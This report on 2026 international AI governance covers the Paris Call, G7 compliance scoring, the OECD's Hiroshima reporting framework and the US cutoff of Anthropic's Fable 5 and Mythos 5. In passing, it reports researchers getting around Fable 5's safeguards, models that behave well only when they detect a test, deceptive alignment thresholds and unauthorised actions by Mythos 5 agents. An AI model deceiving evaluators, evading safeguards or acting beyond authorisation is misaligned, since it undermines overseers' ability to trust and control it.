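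Macron then pursued the subject outside the G7, hosting a meeting in Paris on 9 November that produced the Paris Call, a declaration signed by governments and AI companies. It cites the Hiroshima Process and the Évian meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed on the first day and leaves the declaration open to others. Nine countries had signed by the next day, including Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

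Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call, but the other G7 members, Germany, Italy and the United States, did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, and that Google and Meta did not sign either. Without the United States, the signatory governments have no direct authority over most of the leading developers, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the call themselves.

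The Paris Call is firmer than anything the leaders wrote at Évian. Developers that signed it committed to disclosing known risks and to building ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. But they promised to support outside testing only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements.

All the signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The value of that promise depends on the country, because a company has nothing to comply with if the authority there has set no standard for frontier models. Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

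### Do members keep their promises?

The G7 Research Group has scored members' compliance every year since 1996. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The group averages the scores and converts them into percentages, so +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

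On the promise to sustain investment in AI programmes for small businesses, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average was +0.75, which converts to 88%. The promise to use AI in energy systems also scored 88%, with Japan and the United Kingdom scoring 0. The average for all the Kananaskis promises that the group checked was 80%.

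Other published compliance figures cover more than AI. Kirton gives 91% for Kananaskis, but this is the average for six digital commitments, only two of them specifically about AI. His long-run figure of 74% is an average for 22 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum computing, as the G7 Research Group's *G7 France* shows. The same group puts average compliance on all subjects at 78%, so compliance with these commitments is slightly below average.

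These scores are useful for comparing members but of little use for assessing AI safety. The group assessed only 20 of the 148 Kananaskis commitments, and none of those was about AI safety. Its volunteers work from public information, so they may miss secret work and give credit for press releases. The scores also measure whether a government acted, not whether its action helped or whether it would have done the same without the G7. Most governments were spending money on AI for businesses anyway.

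The scale also favors cautious promises. A promise to "further discuss" AI risks would probably get full marks because of the Bangkok meeting, while a promise to test every frontier model before release might get a 0 if governments tested only half of them. A high average could therefore mean that governments keep their word or that they promise very little.

### Does a voluntary code lead to law, or replace it?

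Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a first step. In their view, governments can agree quickly on good practice, companies get used to it, and legislators later make it compulsory. Critics reply that a voluntary code lets governments claim they have acted and helps companies argue that a law is unnecessary.

In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that the G7 should accept the companies' Évian offer of common standards, but that governments and civil society should help write them and someone must enforce them. Otherwise, he argues, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He also wants the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give smaller developers access to computing power. He thinks purely technical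 standards would solve the companies' problem while giving governments an excuse to do little else.

Wheeler's models are two financial bodies. Countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering risk a place on a blacklist that makes it harder to do business abroad. The Basel Committee sets standards for banks, which national regulators then enforce. (Wheeler says G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bank governors from the larger Group of Ten founded it in 1974.)

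Both examples also support the other side of the argument. Neither body can pass laws, but national authorities gave force to the non-binding standards each wrote. That suggests voluntary standards can become binding rules if they are precise enough to check and someone is willing to punish those who break them.

AI standards do not yet meet either condition. Experts have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, whereas a regulator can measure how much capital a bank holds. Enforcement would also depend heavily on the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models and, as Tanner and colleagues note, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Other members could bar a non-compliant model from their markets, but their own companies and cyber agencies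 would then lose a tool they want.

The EU's experience suggests that a voluntary code need not replace law. The EU helped write the Hiroshima code and still passed its binding AI Act in 2024. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them and report serious incidents, all of which were voluntary under the code. The code deserves little credit for this, because the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before the code existed.

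There is little sign of the code becoming binding rules across the G7 as a whole. In October 2026, three years after the code was agreed, the digital ministers were still discussing voluntary measures for developers to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage, before and after release. The code's first action has almost the same wording. The Hiroshima Process has given seven governments and the EU a common vocabulary, which would save time if they decided to write rules together.

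## What does the OECD learn from AI companies' own reports?

The OECD learns how companies say they manage the risks of AI, but it does not check their answers. By 30 November 2026, about 44 organisations had filed 60 reports through the reporting framework, the questionnaire the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima Process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reported, but Meta and xAI had not.

### The AI Principles and a shared definition

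*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), named for the Hiroshima AI Process, notes that the OECD established its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024 to take account of generative models such as ChatGPT. This work started with governments. The Principles call for AI that benefits people, respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. The 2024 text also touches on loss of control, calling for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that might cause undue harm or that behaves in undesired ways.

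Governments don't have to follow the Principles, but the EU's AI Act, which is binding, closely follows the wording of the OECD's accompanying definition of an AI system. The OECD updated that definition in November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft had relied on a list of programming techniques, which could have gone out of date.

| Part of the definition | OECD | EU AI Act, Article 3 |
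|---|---|---|
| What it is | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" |
| Purpose | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What it does | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Kinds of output | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
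| Effect | Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Independence | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

An email filter that has learned to recognise spam meets both definitions, because it takes in a message, infers whether it is unwanted and decides where to put it. A thermostat that follows an engineer's rule to turn on the heating below 18 degrees would probably meet neither, because it infers nothing.

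A company that sells software in several countries that use the OECD's definition of AI only has to determine once whether its product counts as AI. The definition itself imposes no duties, so the company must still study each country's law, including the EU's AI Act, which imposes many. The definition also doesn't separate systems by how dangerous they are. It covers both spam filters and frontier models, and the EU had to add a separate category for general-purpose models.

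### How the reporting framework works

In March 2024 the G7 decided to monitor how companies apply the voluntary Hiroshima code, and the OECD built a reporting framework to do this. Twenty organisations from ten countries piloted it that summer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025. The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

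| Section | Questions | Example, in simpler words |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How do you test whether a system is ready to leave development? |
| Managing risks and securing information | 8 | How do you limit access to unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Do you publish what your systems can and can't do? |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How do you share information about incidents? |
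| AI-generated content | 2 | Do you label or watermark it? |
| Safety research | 4 | How do you invest in research on security and safety? |
| Benefits to society | 4 | What are you doing to increase the social benefits of AI? |

Any organisation that develops or deploys "advanced" AI can answer, and the OECD interprets "advanced" loosely. The working definition that Bogen and colleagues give closely resembles the general one above and sets no minimum capability. This helps explain why Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, reported alongside OpenAI.

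The organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the AI Principles. That leaves out 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima Process, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

Responding organisations decide how much to write and confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full under their names. It states in a disclaimer on its list of reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. The OECD also recognises participants under a "HAIP Brand". The brand doesn't certify that they follow the code, though a customer could easily think it does.

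The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract more small and medium-sized companies. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI systems, so they can focus on the questions relevant to their role. The new version also covers AI agents and lets companies select the testing tools they use from an OECD catalogue. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the seven sections remain, but some questions have changed and there are now multiple-choice answers alongside the free text.

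Multiple-choice questions should make the reports easier to compare, since companies choose from the same options. They may also make the reports less informative. A reader learns less from a ticked box indicating that a company restricts access to its models than from even a vague paragraph on how it does so.

Companies also helped design the new version. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft says it worked in the informal task force that developed it. Companies know which questions they can realistically answer, but they have an interest in avoiding questions whose answers would embarrass them.

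### Who has reported and who is missing

The OECD's totals for how many organisations have reported differ mostly because they come from different dates. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the 19 organisations that had reported by 23 April 2025. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, became the twentieth in May, in time for the OECD's analysis that September. Five more reported between October and December, which brought the first round to 25. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes all 25 as part of the 2025 analysis, but this must be a mistake, because the last five reported after the analysis came out.

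Another 35 reports followed in 2026, and 16 of them appear to be updates from organisations that had reported the year before. One American entry is unnamed but is probably Google's. Ten of the 2026 reports came from organisations based in France, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported in 2025. Encouragement from France, the 2026 G7 host, probably raised participation, so it could fall under a less interested host.

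When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, but only about 20 had done so by the end of November. The French developer Mistral was among those that had not. Amazon had also promised a new report, but its only report dates from October 2025.

Meta, xAI and China's DeepSeek have never reported either. DeepSeek appears ineligible, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI and does not adhere to the AI Principles. Meta and xAI are American companies, so they could report if they wanted to.

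These absences matter because the missing companies may be the ones with the most serious problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment by an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has filed an OECD report. Meta, however, rose from sixth to fourth place in the index without filing one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists safety policies from Meta and xAI, so a company can publish safety information without using the OECD's questionnaire.

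### What the OECD found in 2025

The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covers the 20 reports then available and summarises what the organisations wrote on each of the seven subjects. It describes its results as preliminary.

Organisations generally described several layers of protection, such as filtering training data, testing in secure environments and releasing systems in stages. Larger technology companies used more advanced methods to evaluate risks and paid more attention to dangers to society as a whole. Few organisations made wide use of technical labels such as watermarks, though most told users when AI was involved, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

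Developers of highly capable models also described capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before development continues. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) instead describes "Critical Capability Levels", some for misuse and others for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

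The reports usefully show that both companies set such thresholds and that Google watches for a danger close to loss of control. But the companies use different scales, so a government that read both reports could not tell whether a model rated "High" at OpenAI would reach a critical level at Google.

Some of what the reports had in common came from binding law. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), an article on the analysis, reported wide variation between the reports but an emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. Companies that already have to prepare documents for the EU can reuse them in a voluntary report, which may be one reason they volunteer.

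When the OECD (2025) announced the analysis, it said leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but Perset and Fialho Esposito relied on 20 reports written by organisations that chose to take part. They could use these to show that developers say similar things about security, but they would have needed other evidence to show that the systems had become more secure.

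### How three companies say they protect their models

One question is about protection against theft. Companies must explain how they limit access to unreleased weights, how often they review their security and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. An allied government worried about a case like the stolen weights would want good answers to all three. OpenAI and Google gave these answers in April 2025, before version 2.0 changed the format.

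| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Only people whose roles require it | Models stay on Google's own infrastructure; no description of who has access to the weights |
| Insider threats | A dedicated team, with staff training, monitoring and investigations | A dedicated team, and monitoring around the clock |
| Outside audits | An independent audit at least once a year | Regular evaluations and audits, which "can involve" outside experts |
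| Findings from audits | None given | None given |

The most useful difference is in the audits. OpenAI made a definite statement, so a journalist or a government could ask for the name of the auditor and the date of the last audit. Google didn't commit to using outside experts. This doesn't show that Google's security is worse, because it may commission more outside audits than it mentioned.

In their answers, neither company said how many people can copy the weights or whether it has caught anyone trying. Neither mentioned two-person control, which the Five Eyes agencies had recommended a year earlier to organisations that run AI models. Both said their own experts test their defences by attacking them, but neither said how the defences performed.

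Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers readers to two parts of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same. The report is 10 pages long, compared with 28 for Google's, 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

A short report is not a sign of poor safety. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly because the company was relatively transparent. About a third of the first 24 reports relied heavily on links, but a company can change the linked pages. Someone checking in 2028 whether Anthropic has kept its promises from 2025 might find only the latest version.

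Companies have good reason to leave out some details, because a precise description of how they guard their model weights would help thieves. The OECD also forbids respondents to include confidential or sensitive information. Even an honest company's report therefore can't include some of the facts that security officials most need.

### Is voluntary disclosure worth having?

The best argument for the framework is that organisations use it. American model developers, Japanese telephone companies and French start-ups all submitted reports within two years, and no single country's law could easily have got reports from all of them. Small companies can see how larger ones organise testing and borrow what suits them. Business customers can check the reports for warning signs before they choose a supplier.

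Preparing a report can help a company even if no outsider reads it. Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. For example, a company that has to explain who handles an AI incident may discover that two departments each thought the other did. However, the evidence for these benefits comes from organisations that had chosen to take part.

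Bogen and colleagues looked beyond the participants. They studied 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They concluded that it has significant value but that most answers are too general and hard to verify. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon give general funding to Brookings, which published the study, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out.)

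Many organisations did not separate their current practices from their plans. They described tests but seldom gave error rates or scores. Thirteen reported on the whole company, ten on both the company and particular models, and one mainly on particular models. A customer comparing two AI models might therefore find a description of one but only a general company policy for the other.

The answers lacked evidence partly because many questions amounted to "Does your organisation do X?", which companies could answer with little more than yes. Version 2.0 may reduce the confusion about roles, but its multiple-choice questions can't provide the missing evidence.

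About half of the survey respondents were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so they were probably more interested in AI policy than most people who buy or use AI. Ordinary business customers are likely to be less aware of the framework, which weakens the argument that reports help them choose.

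Participants strongly object to any ranking of the reports because they think it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their concern is reasonable. Suppose one company admits that 300 employees could copy its model weights until it cut the number to 20, while another writes only that it has "strict controls". A careless ranking might favour the second company, although the first has told readers far more.

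But if nobody compares the reports, the first company gets little credit for its candour and the second has no reason to improve its answer. Companies may also resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. It would be better to grade answers on how specific and well supported they are than on how good they make the company look, because that would reward the company that admitted the problem.

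### What independent checks would add

Outsiders can already check whether a company has answered a question. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* asked how OpenAI acquires the data for its models. The company listed public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users and trainers. The report gave this answer a score of 0, presumably because it named types of source rather than how OpenAI obtains the data. OpenAI gave the OECD a similarly general answer about training data, citing trade secrets, and the OECD published it without comment.

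Checking whether an answer is true requires access to the company's systems and staff. Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports show which parts an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when the audit took place and what it found. OpenAI says it already has yearly security audits, so it could publish a short summary of them. An auditor might confirm that fewer than 30 people can access the weights, that no one acting alone can copy them and that the company has fixed two faults. An allied government would learn much more from this than from the current answer, and thieves would gain little.

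A company can answer truthfully and still describe a weak safeguard. An auditor could confirm that the company ran every test it had promised, even if those tests would miss a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Finding such a weakness requires outsiders to test the model itself, and some already do. OpenAI told the OECD that it had worked with the American and British AI institutes and with two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo Research, and that it publishes some of their findings. These disclosures are among the most valuable parts of its report because readers can look up what the outsiders found.

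Full audits would be too expensive for a ten-person start-up, and if the OECD required them from everyone, many small organisations would probably leave. It could ask for them only from frontier developers, which have more money and whose models pose greater risks, but companies such as xAI could still stay away. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could consider good reports when they decide what to buy, which might persuade some of the missing developers to take part. But the chance of a contract would also give companies more reason to exaggerate, so governments would need to have the answers checked before relying on them.

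## What happened to allies when the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models?

Allied governments, companies and public services lost access to Anthropic's two newest models overnight in June 2026. They appear to have had no warning, and Five Eyes members were treated no better than anyone else. The public model, Fable 5, came back for everyone on 1 July. Mythos 5, the version for defending computer networks, came back for American organisations first. By December, neither the United States nor any ally had published rules on which allies may use models like it.

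### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including separate AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards so that defenders can use it to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic gave it only to selected members of the Project Glasswing programme.

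Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the method exposed Mythos-level abilities and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic considered the finding minor and later reported that, in its own tests, less capable models could identify the same flaws. The government has not published any results that contradict this.

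At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. It was late evening in London and Saturday morning in Canberra. Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

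Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Its other models stayed available.

Some observers thought the government was really punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" in March. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that others thought Anthropic had invited the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. If the first group was right, allies lost access because of a dispute that didn't involve them. But two weeks later OpenAI also limited the release of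 a new model at the government's request, so that dispute can't be the whole explanation.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to American chip companies about sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned specific customers, but this one covered nearly everyone outside the United States.

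Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds that Lutnick gave:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told reporters that the department had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald.
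- A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation on military intelligence fits the order poorly, because it concerns a list of countries that threaten the United States and Lutnick applied it to people from every country. He could have argued that a Chinese officer might get hold of a New Zealander's account, but he didn't make that argument in the letter.

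The order was also new because it treated the use of a model as an export. An export normally means that a foreigner receives the technology itself, which can happen even inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to an Australian colleague, the law can treat that as a "deemed export" to Australia.

A person who uses Fable 5 receives only the model's answers. Anthropic's computers run the model, and the user never sees the weights. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. Mayer Brown also points out that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department did not yet have that power.

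Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against a reply the government might make, that remote users can still copy a model's abilities through distillation. The definition of a deemed export excludes finished software, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. It would be odd to ignore that risk but treat every conversation with an AI model as an export.

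On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case less urgent but left the department's reading of the law in place. Under that reading, the department could cut off foreigners from almost any American AI service by sending a single private letter.

The AUKUS export exemption gave Australia and Britain no protection, because Lutnick used the separate rules for civilian technology.

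### What allies lost

For most people in allied countries, the cutoff was an inconvenience. Banks, law firms and government offices had been rushing to adopt this kind of software, according to The Edge Singapore, but they could use an older Anthropic model or a competitor's instead. American users were in the same position.

Organisations that used Mythos to defend themselves had more to lose. Anthropic had given access to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power, water and communications, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Arab News. If a water company had begun scanning the software that controls its pumps, it would have had an incomplete list of flaws and been unable to use the same model to check its repairs.

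It is hard to say how many organisations were in that position. Mythos 5 was only three days old, although Anthropic had given a small group access to a version of Mythos in April. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes the expansion to more than 15 countries as a plan to add 150 organisations, so some may still have been waiting for access when the order came. There seems to be no public report of a hospital or utility suffering a breach because of the shutdown.

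Government testers lost access as well. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the order made no exception for foreign governments. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations. The EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

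### Consultation and the Five Eyes

There is no public sign that Washington consulted any ally beforehand, and it did not carry out a formal review across its own government. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review was required. Kessler said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications, do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. Someone may have consulted them informally, but the procedure gave the officials who deal with allies every day no formal chance to ask how the cutoff would affect foreign users such as British hospitals.

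Five Eyes countries were not exempt from the cutoff. The British government denied reports that it had asked for an exemption, though it said it was in contact with Washington and Anthropic. According to ASPI's digest of the coverage, the US administration reportedly did not intend to exempt G7 allies either.

The effect was similar to putting a NOFORN marking, which bars release to foreign nationals, on a commercial product, except that the order did not cover foreigners who live permanently in the United States. On 22 June, ten days into the shutdown, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies publicly advised defenders to use AI, while the model Anthropic had released for that purpose was still offline.

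### The G7 dinner and the return of the models

On Monday 15 June, at the opening dinner of the Évian summit, representatives of several G7 countries raised the idea of "trusted partners" with Lutnick. These partners, either countries or companies, would get access to the most advanced American models. The allies argued that better tools would help them defend themselves against rivals such as China, which was also an American goal.

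The talks were exploratory and nothing was agreed, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The diplomatic sources mostly described the G7 leaders' representatives talking to Lutnick, although several headlines said the leaders themselves had discussed the idea. Some of the leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the summit, but RUSI says they did not discuss the order with him. President Macron publicly criticised the order, calling the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects, according to the Grenada Chronicle.

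Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he told Anthropic that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex named the partners, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies on it. Chatham House notes that all were American.

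The exemption also covered these organisations' foreign employees, so an Australian who worked for an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but an Australian power company could not. The government evidently accepted foreign users if they worked for an American employer it trusted.

Four days later the US government lifted the controls entirely, as Anthropic and Lutnick both confirmed on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff to help with testing.

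| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 in the United States | Mythos 5 in allied countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Selected organisations | Selected organisations |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved organisations | No allied organisations |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved organisations | Access pending, with some granted later |

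Allies did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. Companies no longer needed a licence to export it, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners. After 18 days with its best products offline, Anthropic had good reason to ask first. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

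This informal control is harder for allies to deal with than the original order. They could read the order once the press published it, and a customer could challenge it in court. It's much less clear whom a Canadian hospital should ask when no rule prevents it from using a model but the company is waiting for Washington's approval.

### What became of the trusted partners

The phrase "trusted partners" remained in use, but mainly as the name of an American programme. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can work with US officials to choose these partners, which get a new model before the public does. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* later described membership as highly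 sought after among American companies, though outsiders were confused about the programme.

Allies got access unevenly. On 10 September, The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported that the European Commission had confirmed the agency's access to Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded Britain's AI Security Institute from testing a model before release.

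The reason emerged later that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

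The policy can't have been a complete ban, because the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier. American testers may have finished with that model sooner. The request became public two days after President Trump met the British prime minister in New York, where Britain announced its new defence partnership with the United States on AI. Close military cooperation evidently didn't guarantee early access to commercial models.

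On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind again and dropped the request, so American developers could once more give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented.

By November, access to Anthropic's restricted models looked more orderly. Organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, through programmes that verify whether they do security work or life sciences research. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory entry, describes the kinds of work that qualify and does not mention nationality. That suggests an allied hospital's security team could apply, but it doesn't show how many foreign applicants Anthropic has accepted or whether the US government can veto them.

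The closest thing to a new agreement among allies came in mid-November, when the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes no promise of access to models, so a country could help protect American AI under such an accord and still have no right to use it.

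In August, the Five Country Ministerial vaguely promised timely access. But by December, no public agreement gave an allied government a right to use American frontier models, and the trusted-partner scheme had no published criteria or member list.

### The American case for acting alone

The United States had three plausible reasons to act without its allies. One was that the risk of leaks grows with each organisation that has access. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. The news site Parameter relayed reports that a China-linked group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos.

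If those reports are right, the worry was reasonable, but they do not show that the access came through an ally. The known weakness in Fable 5 was in its safeguards, and an American company discovered it. A foreign spy using a stolen American identity could have exploited it as easily as a spy in London. Remote access is also easier to cut off than a stolen copy. Restricting access by nationality was therefore a crude way to prevent leaks, and the government partly abandoned it when it exempted the foreign employees of approved organisations.

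Speed is a better reason for not consulting allies first. If officials believed that anyone could use Fable 5 to attack a power grid, they could not spend a week consulting dozens of governments. The letter worked within hours, faster than any G7 or Five Eyes procedure could have. Even so, calling four close intelligence partners would have taken minutes, and officials could have done it after sending the letter.

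Urgency also explains the cutoff of Fable 5 better than the cutoff of Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort hundreds of millions of Fable 5 users by nationality overnight, but it knew which organisations had Mythos 5 because it had chosen them. The government could have exempted allied hospitals and utilities within days. The government's list of more than 100 American organisations shows that it had a way to do so.

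The United States could also argue that it was responsible for Anthropic because the company is based there. No other government had the same direct power to stop Anthropic. If someone had used Fable 5 to attack a hospital in Manchester, people there would have asked why Washington had done nothing. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

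That responsibility justifies a power to stop a dangerous release. It does less to justify giving American defenders a head start over allied ones, which was the effect after 26 June and the stated aim in September. A short head start may do little harm when an American company repairs a flaw in a product that British hospitals also use, because the hospitals benefit once they install the update. But nobody in the United States is likely to check software that only British hospitals use.

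### The allied case

More than 100 cyber security experts urged Washington to lift the ban because it took a useful tool away from defenders. ASPI quotes Alex Stamos, who led the group, as saying they were "in a race against our adversaries to find and fix these bugs". Chatham House says that keeping out allied AI institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

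The shutdown probably did little immediate damage to allied defences, because it lasted less than three weeks and other models could do much of the same work. The EU, for example, had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cyber security. The British cyber security agency said that ordinary good practice could also have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw that autumn.

A longer exclusion would be more serious, because each new model may find flaws that the previous one missed. The United States would also lose the benefit of foreign testing. Britain's institute later published findings about unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 agents, and such discoveries help the American companies that use the same model.

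The facts support the allies' complaint about dependence much more strongly. People in dozens of countries lost access to software they were using because of one letter sent on a Friday evening. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said this can happen "with over-reliance on certain models", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He blamed nobody but said it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify. Politicians in Britain, France and the Netherlands also voiced alarm, and some public figures described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

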